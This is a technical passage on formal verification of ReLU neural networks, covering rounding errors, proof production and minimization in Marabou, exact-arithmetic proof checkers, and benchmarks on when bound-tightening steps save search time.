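LP solvers add another source of error because they stop when a solution is optimal within a tolerance, by default 10⁻⁶ in Gurobi. The reported maximum can therefore be slightly below the true one, which makes it too tight as an upper bound. The verifier can add a safety margin or, better, recompute the bound from the LP's dual weights, which give a valid bound even if they aren't quite optimal.

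Bookkeeping mistakes, such as reusing a backward bound in a query about another property, can cause much larger errors. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) proves that a refuted combination of phases stays refuted if the new query refines the old one, meaning that every solution of the new query also solves the old one. By the same reasoning, bounds derived for y ≥ 0.25 also hold for y ≥ 0.5, but not for z ≥ 1.4.

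Another mistake is to keep a branch's bounds after backtracking out of it. In the query with x1 in [0, 1], the solver sets f1 ≤ 0 in the inactive branch of ReLU 1 and correctly finds that branch UNSAT. If it keeps this bound in the active branch, then f1 = b1 = 0 there, which gives z = 0.5. The solver closes that branch too and misses the counterexample.

### Wrong answers from a complete verifier

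A complete verifier should always reach the right answer eventually, but that assumes exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this assumption can fail in practice. For a pretrained network, they efficiently found inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in its own computations and in the network's.

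### Storing a justification with each bound

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proofs of UNSAT to Marabou. The method relies on a version of Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear equations has no solution within given bounds, then some weighted sum of them is a single equation that also has no solution within those bounds. The proof is therefore a vector of weights, one per equation.

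The paper's example network computes b1 = x1 − x2 and b2 = −2·f1, and its output is y = f2. The query asks whether y can lie in [0.25, 0.5] for x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1]. When both ReLUs are active, the equations are:

1. x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
2. −2·f1 − b2 = 0
3. f2 − y = 0
4. b1 − f1 = 0
5. b2 − f2 = 0

The solver tightens three bounds and records how it obtained each one:

| New bound | Equation used | Stored vector |
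|---|---|---|
| b1 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| f1 ≥ 1 | 4 | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| b2 ≤ −2·1 = −2 | 2 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

Each new vector is the vector of the equation used, plus the vectors of the earlier bounds multiplied by their coefficients. The last one is −2·(1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). To check it, multiply the five equations by −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0 and add them up. The terms with b1 and f1 cancel, which leaves

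b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ −4 + 2 = −2.

The active phase requires b2 ≥ 0, so this search state has no solution. (The paper also assumes b1 ≤ 0.5, which the first new bound already contradicts. The longer derivation is only for illustration.)

The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers. Any weighted sum of the equations holds for every solution, so if the checker uses exact arithmetic, a rounding error in a multiplier can make it reject a proof but can't make it accept a false bound.

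Marabou stores two vectors per variable, one for each current bound, and overwrites each vector when its bound improves. Each vector derives its bound directly from the ground bounds, which come from the query, the case splits and the ReLU rules. Storage therefore doesn't grow with the number of row tightenings. For an ACAS Xu network, the vectors contain about 372,000 numbers, not counting auxiliary variables.

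### Lemmas for ReLU rules

A sum of equations can't justify a bound that depends on f = max(0, b), so Marabou records such a bound as a lemma. The lemma contains the original bound, the vector that proves it, the name of the rule applied to it and the resulting bound. For example, if the vector for f ≤ 5 is valid, the checker accepts b ≤ 5 because one of the permitted ReLU rules gives b the same upper bound as f.

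The running query needs both kinds of proof. Take the branch where ReLU 6 is active. Its row gives f1 ≥ 0.5 and f2 ≥ 0.5, and two lemmas turn these bounds into a1 ≤ 0 and a2 ≤ 0 for the auxiliary variables. Adding the rows for b1, b2 and b6 and subtracting the auxiliary rows for ReLUs 1 and 2 gives

2·x1 + a1 + a2 − b6 − 2.5 = 0.

The left side is at most 2 + 0 + 0 − 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it can't be zero. If the constant in b6 is 2.000001 instead of 2.5, row tightening alone needs about a million rounds to close this branch, while the proof is still a single vector. However, the left side is then at most −0.000001, so exact arithmetic matters much more.

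The complete proof is a tree that matches the search tree, with case splits at the inner nodes and a contradiction at each leaf. The checker confirms that each split covers both phases, checks the lemmas and adds up the equations at the leaves. It never pivots or divides. It also tracks which bounds apply in each branch, so it rejects any proof that relies on a bound from another branch.

### The ACAS Xu test

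Isac and colleagues ran the proof-producing version of Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries. It returned UNSAT for 113, and the proofs for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Marabou's own checker certified all but 77 of the leaves, or over 99.99%. A proof is complete only if every leaf passes, and 97 of the 113 proofs were complete.

cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver, proved each of the 77 rejected leaves UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right even where its proofs were faulty. This suggests it is practical to use the fast verifier for most of the search and a slower, more precise solver for the few leaves whose proofs fail.

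Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. All unsupported tightening methods were switched off during the tests, so this figure probably excludes the time lost by not using them.

### What the proofs cover

| Step | Status in the 2022 proof mode | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Row tightening | supported | one vector |
| ReLU rules | supported | a vector and a named rule |
| Case splits | supported | a check that both phases are covered |
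| Preprocessing | runs without a proof | none yet |
| DeepPoly and similar analyses | switched off | would need proofs of the ReLUs' linear bounds |

LP tightening should fit this framework fairly easily, because the dual weights already form a vector of multipliers. A bound from a mixed-integer program would need its own proof tree.

These exclusions can make the search longer. For example, DeepPoly and row tightening together close the running query without a split, but the supported methods need one.

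If preprocessing changes the query incorrectly, the solver can produce a valid proof about the wrong query. Even a complete proof applies only to the network as a mathematical function. The deployed network rounds its results, as the solver does, but possibly with a different precision or order of operations.

### Making proofs smaller

Marabou stores a lemma whenever a ReLU rule tightens a bound, whether or not the lemma later helps to close a branch. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step method for removing the unnecessary lemmas.

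The first step starts at a leaf and identifies the bounds in its weighted sum, then the lemmas used to derive those bounds, and so on back to the query. In the running query, the solver can delete a lemma that fixes ReLU 5 because the lemma never appears in this chain.

The second step uses the margin by which the sum is negative. If replacing a lemma's bound with the original one would still leave the sum below zero, the leaf doesn't need that lemma. In the running example, the margin is 0.5. Without the lemma a1 ≤ 0, the upper bound of a1 returns to 2 and the sum can reach 1.5, so the lemma has to stay. (The paper's pseudocode also drops lemmas when the sum becomes exactly zero. At a leaf this would destroy the contradiction, so an implementation should require a strictly negative sum.)

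The table shows the combined effect of both steps on average proof size, measured as the number of vectors, and on running times. The averages cover only queries that all versions solved:

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | +11% | −88% |
| Control certificates | 163,592 | 51,284 | +7% | −81% |
| MNIST robustness | 49,202 | 8,820 | +24% | −84% |
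| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,853 | −2% | −29% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | +5% | −66% |
| Text classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | +2% | −84% |

Most of the reduction in proof size comes from the first step. Smaller proofs can also keep the solver from running out of memory. On 180 ACAS Xu queries with a 16 GB limit, the original version ran out of memory on 57 and proved 82 UNSAT. With the first step alone, it never ran out of memory and proved 107 UNSAT, although 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit. Adding the second step made the average proof smaller still, but the solver ran out of memory on 11 queries and proved 104 UNSAT.

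Proof production still works only on fairly small networks. Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version could reasonably handle. One of the larger networks was the MNIST network, which has seven layers of 250 ReLUs. They list support for methods such as DeepPoly as future work.

### Checkers with exact arithmetic

Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect its verdict too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a rewrite of the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. The paper proves that a valid leaf vector rules out every solution, that ReLU splits cover all cases and that Marabou's eight ReLU rules are correct. It leaves a correctness proof for the whole checker to future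 work.

The new checker is more reliable but much slower. On 90 robot-navigation queries, it took about 106 seconds per proof, while the original took 0.05 seconds.

PICID, which combines Marabou with a SAT solver, writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format. Carcara, an independent checker, then verifies them in exact arithmetic. Carcara isn't formally verified, but it is much smaller than PICID. Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID gave a wrong answer on one query, and the proof helped identify the steps that could have caused the error.

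When a vector fails Marabou's initial check, PICID marks the step as a "hole", meaning it is unproved. PICID supports only ReLU networks, and its proofs don't cover preprocessing.

### Checks a user can run

Most of these checks work with any verifier that can log its bounds:

1. **Run every counterexample through the deployed network.** Use the same software and precision as in deployment, because a violation by a tiny margin may disappear there.
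2. **Compare bounds with sampled inputs.** Compute every neuron's value for many allowed inputs. A single value outside a forward bound proves that the bound is wrong. For a bound derived after a split, use only inputs that satisfy the split. Leave out backward bounds, since ordinary inputs may violate them.
3. **Plant a counterexample.** Choose an input, compute the output and ask whether the network can reach a slightly smaller value. The answer must be SAT. If the verifier reports UNSAT, find the first bound in the log that excludes the planted input in a search state that should contain it. This test also works for backward bounds.
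4. **Require a margin before fixing a phase.** For example, treat a ReLU as active only if l is at least 10⁻⁵, then repeat the query. If the answer changes, the original result depended on a bound very close to zero and needs an exact check. The margin can cause extra splits, since even ReLU 3, with its exact lower bound of 0, becomes unfixed.
5. **Produce a proof for important UNSAT results.** Count the rejected leaves or holes and send them to an exact solver. To test preprocessing separately, evaluate sampled inputs in both the original network and the preprocessed equations, and compare the outputs.

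## Measuring whether a tightening step pays for itself

Computing a correct bound can take more time than the bound saves. The same tightening step can shorten the search on one set of queries and more than double the total time on another, so users need measurements on queries like their own.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Average width of the bounds, u − l | Whether any bound reached zero |
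| Number of fixed ReLUs | Whether the search would have split on them |
| Search states visited | How long each state takes |
| Average time per state | How many states there are |
| Queries solved within a time limit | How much time the step saves on queries that were solvable anyway |

Bound width and the number of fixed ReLUs are easy to measure because they are available before the search starts, but they can be poor predictors of how the search will go. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, α-CROWN's bounds were 44% narrower than CROWN's on average and left 11% fewer ReLUs unfixed, but the final MILP was hardly faster and the verifier decided one query fewer.

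A new bound shortens the search if it fixes a phase that the verifier would have split on, or if it shrinks a relaxation enough to close a search state. Otherwise, the verifier visits the same states as before and wastes the time it spent on the bound. In the running network, DeepPoly halves the width of b5's bounds, from [−0.5, 3.5] to [−0.5, 1.5], but ReLU 5 stays unfixed. A bound like this may still help deeper in the tree, where it can combine with a split to close a state. This is a reason to measure complete searches as well as the root.

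Averages can also mislead, because a single query can dominate them. Zhao and colleagues report the optimum of the final MILP's linear relaxation, where a value of zero or more proves the property immediately. This optimum averaged −0.64 with MILP bounds over all earlier layers and −24.8 with MILP bounds over a window of layers, yet using the window gave slightly narrower bounds and decided one more query. One value near −2,000 among the 85 queries would be enough to explain the gap, so comparing such values query by query is better.

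### The tally for the running network

The next table shows what each method achieves at the root of the running query. The last column gives the number of leaves in the proof if the verifier splits on ReLUs 1 and 2 first, uses triangle relaxations and recomputes its bounds after every split.

| Bounds | Unfixed ReLUs | Worst-case leaves | Leaves in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 5 | 32 | 5 |
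| DeepPoly | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| LP for each neuron | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| MILP for each neuron | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepPoly with backward analysis | query closed | 1 | 1 |

Solving the LPs fixes the phase of ReLU 5, which halves the worst-case number of leaves, but the actual proof has as many leaves as it does with DeepPoly. This is because ReLU 5 has no effect on y, so a sensible splitting rule would never have selected it for a split.

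The MILP row leaves out the two splits inside the MILP solver. Anyone who counts search states should include those inside external solvers, or compare total time instead.

### The break-even rule

Let N0 be the number of search states without the step and N1 the number with it. Each state takes time t without the step, the step adds time c to each state, and C is any one-off cost at the root. The step saves time if

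N1(t + c) + C < N0·t.

Suppose a search visits 10,000 states at 20 milliseconds each, which takes 200 seconds. A tightening step that adds 60 milliseconds per state raises the time per state to 80 milliseconds, so it saves time only if it reduces the number of states visited to fewer than 2,500. In a full binary tree, that means removing two levels of splits.

If the verifier runs the same step at every fifth state, the step adds an average of 12 milliseconds per state and the limit rises to 6,250 states. A 40-second step that runs only at the root has to remove just 2,000 of the 10,000 states to break even. When several queries share the same root bounds, C is divided among them.

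Reluplex took about 0.26 seconds per split on the ACAS Xu property that needed 1.5 million splits. If tightening had added a second after each split, it would have had to prevent 79% of the splits to avoid increasing the total time.

The safest estimate of t + c is the total search time with the step, divided by N1. Timing the step alone isn't enough, because the step can also change t. A fixed ReLU makes the linear problem in a state easier, and the states that the step removes may be the ones that were quick to close.

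Whether tightening saves time overall also depends on the hardware. Compared with CROWN, the window method of Zhao and colleagues added 87 seconds of tightening and saved 281 seconds in the final MILP, but it had 512 CPU threads available. If all of them were busy throughout, and tightening slowed in proportion with fewer threads, the method would break even at about 160 threads. Some threads were probably idle, so the break-even point is likely to be lower.

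### A test that reports states and times

Clip-and-Verify (Zhou et al., 2025) reports both numbers, so we can check the rule on real searches. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input ranges, and complete clipping also tightens individual neurons. In the table, the relaxed version clips after each split instead of before it, which the paper calls reordering. The break-even column gives the number of states at which complete clipping, at its measured time per state, would have taken as long as relaxed clipping.

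| Benchmark | States, relaxed | States, complete | Break-even | Time, relaxed (s) | Time, complete (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 6.2 million | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 2.56 million | 1.53 million | 1.37 million | 150 | 169 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 2.30 million | 2.14 million | 0.88 million | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Both versions verified the same number of queries on each benchmark. Complete clipping saved time only on lsnc, where it removed 92% of the states, although the time per state rose by a factor of nearly 11, the largest increase of any benchmark. On ACAS Xu it removed 40% of the states but still took longer overall. On nn4sys it removed only 7%, and each state took 2.6 times as long.

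The paper also gives results for α,β-CROWN without clipping. Compared with this baseline, complete clipping halved the number of states on nn4sys but took 80% longer. These times are less comparable because the paper marks the baseline with the symbol it uses for competition results, which may come from another machine.

Complete clipping did better on very long searches. On a query about a flying robot's controller, the verifier without clipping hit the three-day limit, while relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. On a harder version of the problem, only complete clipping finished, taking 29 hours.

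### Intervals, symbolic bounds and DeepPoly on ACAS Xu

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) compares three bounding methods inside CEGARETTE, a tool that uses Marabou to verify simplified versions of a network. CEGARETTE merges neurons so that the output can only increase. If the simplified network can't exceed a threshold, neither can the original. If Marabou finds a counterexample that isn't one for the original network, CEGARETTE undoes some of the merging and tries again.

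Bounds let CEGARETTE raise the threshold and avoid some of these false counterexamples. In the paper's example, the goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 800. The original network's output is at most 714 and the simplified network's output is at least 1,400, so merging adds at least 686. CEGARETTE can therefore check whether the simplified output exceeds 1,486 (800 + 686). The simplified output never exceeds 1,470, so CEGARETTE proves the property on the first attempt.

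The test covered 900 robustness queries, each with a two-hour limit on one core:

| Bounds | Finished | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 397 | 463 |
| Symbolic | 851 | 49 |
| DeepPoly | 833 | 67 |

(The row for intervals adds up to 860. Even if the missing 40 queries all finished, intervals would still be far behind.)

The verifier timed out far less often with DeepPoly than with intervals, and least often with symbolic bounds. Cohen and colleagues attribute the advantage of symbolic bounds over DeepPoly to speed, since they consider symbolic bounds less precise but quicker to compute. Precision may also contribute, because neither method always gives tighter bounds, as ReLU 5 in the running network shows.

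The large gap between intervals and the other two methods is convincing. The gap between symbolic bounds and DeepPoly is less so, because it is only 18 queries, or 2%, and Cohen and colleagues note that slight changes to a query can lead to very different searches. The test uses these bounds only to set the threshold, so it doesn't show which analysis works best at Marabou's own search states.

In a second result from the same paper, the better tool depends on the measure. CEGARETTE finished 851 ACAS Xu queries, while its predecessor, which doesn't raise the threshold, finished 397. But among the queries that both tools finished, the predecessor was faster on 272 and CEGARETTE on 115. A user with mostly easy queries could reasonably prefer the predecessor.

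### Marabou 2.0 against an early version

Wu and colleagues ran Marabou 2.0 and an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications, with one core, 8 GB of memory and an hour per query. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version.

This is good evidence for upgrading, but it doesn't show which change helped. The early version used symbolic bounds, whereas version 2.0 uses DeepPoly by default. Version 2.0 also has a different search procedure, faster preprocessing and case splits that only update bounds. The comparison leaves out tightening with LPs and MILPs because Wu and colleagues ran it without an external solver.

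SAT and UNSAT results also need separate treatment. On queries about loops in a robot's path, the time for one SAT query fell from 1,763 seconds to 0.5, while the time for another rose from 0.4 seconds to 35.8. A search for a counterexample can stop as soon as it finds one, so a small change in the order of splits can greatly change how long the search takes. An UNSAT search has to close every branch, so its time depends less on luck.

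### LP and MILP bounds

Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a general rule, but their evidence on verification is fairly limited. They tested one network for each of four architectures, with ten images per network, for a total of 40 queries per type of bound. On the network with two layers of 800 neurons, LP bounds brought more queries within 1% of the optimum than MILP bounds did.

The simplest bounds in this test are looser than interval propagation because they use one number for a whole layer. To get that number, multiply the largest bound in the previous layer by the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron, then add the largest absolute constant. In the running network, this gives 2·1 + 2 = 4 for the first layer and 2·4 + 3.5 = 11.5 for the second. So b4 would have the range [−11.5, 11.5], compared with [−3.5, 0.5] from interval propagation. If bounds this loose work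 well on shallow networks, a slow tightening step is hard to justify there. But the test doesn't include DeepPoly, so it doesn't measure how much LPs improve the bounds Marabou computes by default.

Badilla and colleagues left the tightening time out of the one-hour limit because its importance depends on how often a user solves models with the same bounds. A user with a single query has to add the tightening time back.

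*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports a larger test, comparing interval and LP bounds on 1,080 small networks with two inputs and up to ten hidden layers. Two-thirds of the networks use a ReLU with a capped output. Gurobi had 300 seconds to minimise each network's output. LP bounds were on average 0.54 times as wide as interval bounds, and they raised the share of fixed neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that Gurobi solved with both kinds of bounds, LP bounds reduced the time to 0.57 times that with interval bounds, but they hardly increased the number of problems solved.

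These two results are compatible. If a step reduces every solving time to 57%, the only extra problems it solves within the 300-second limit are those that would otherwise have taken up to about 526 seconds. Solving times for hard problems can be hundreds of times the limit, so few of them fall in that range. Removing a fixed fraction of the time helps someone with thousands of easy queries, but someone with a few very hard queries needs a step that removes whole levels of the search tree.

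### Running a fair ablation

An ablation compares versions of a tool that differ in one component. The comparison of joint bounds in Marabou comes close, since Shmuel and Katz changed only the first tightening pass, and so does the test of Venus's dependencies, which reduced average times without solving more queries. To run one for a tightening step:

1. Change one setting and keep the tool version, hardware, number of threads and time limit the same. Tighter bounds can also change which ReLU the verifier splits on. To separate this effect, repeat the test with a fixed splitting order.
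2. Add the step to a basic version, then remove it from the full version. The two tests can disagree. On the running query, adding DeepPoly to interval propagation saves two splits, but removing it from a version that also solves a MILP for each neuron changes nothing, because the MILPs fix the same ReLUs.
3. Record the root time, the number of states and the time per state separately. A step may be worth running at the root even if it is too slow for every state.
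4. Report SAT and UNSAT queries in separate tables. State counts are most informative for UNSAT queries that both versions solve.
5. Include timeouts in the result. One common method counts each unsolved query as twice the time limit. A plot of solved queries against time avoids having to choose a penalty.
6. Repeat the runs with several random seeds. Marabou's default search procedure makes random choices, so a difference of a few queries may disappear in the next run.

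Mean times over solved queries can mislead, even in careful papers, because they may cover different sets of queries. On the oval22 benchmark of image classifiers, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of verified queries from 25 to 27 and the mean time from 32 to 46 seconds. If the times for the original 25 queries stayed the same, two additional queries of about 231 seconds each would explain the whole increase. Comparing times on the 25 shared queries would show whether clipping made the tool slower on them.

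### Choosing steps by inputs, depth and time

For networks with up to about ten inputs, a sensible start is to compute fast bounds at every state and split the input ranges, because the splits provide much of the tightening that a slower analysis would. On ACAS Xu, symbolic bounds and DeepPoly both did far better than intervals in CEGARETTE, and relaxed clipping was faster than complete clipping in α,β-CROWN. Slower tightening at every state becomes attractive when the search runs for hours or visits tens of millions of states.

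For an image classifier with hundreds of inputs, DeepPoly is a reasonable default, and any slower step should run at the root first. Results from Liao and colleagues suggest that a query still open after 30 seconds is a good candidate for partly exact MILPs or joint bounds, and that continuing the same search is usually a poor use of time. They ran α,β-CROWN on six hard networks with limits of 10, 30 and 2,000 seconds. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 seconds increased the share of verified images by one to six percentage points. Raising it from 30 to 2,000 seconds added at most five more, and none on one network.

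Network size is a weak guide to which queries will need this, since the easiest network Liao and colleagues tested was also by far the largest. A short trial run is more informative.

Depth affects both sides of the break-even rule. Tightening helps more on a deep network, but *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that the time for a full LP pass scales badly with network depth and size. On a network with two or three hidden layers, fast bounds may be enough. On a deeper one, a user can apply LPs to the ReLUs that DeepPoly leaves unfixed and save MILPs for the last layers, if the time limit allows.

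When each query has a limit of a few seconds, slow tightening rarely saves more time than it uses, as Zhao and colleagues found with short time limits. With an hour per query, or with many queries about the same input region, a root step that takes minutes can be worthwhile. N0, t and the step's running time can be measured on 20 or 30 typical queries, and the break-even rule then gives the fraction of search states the step has to remove.
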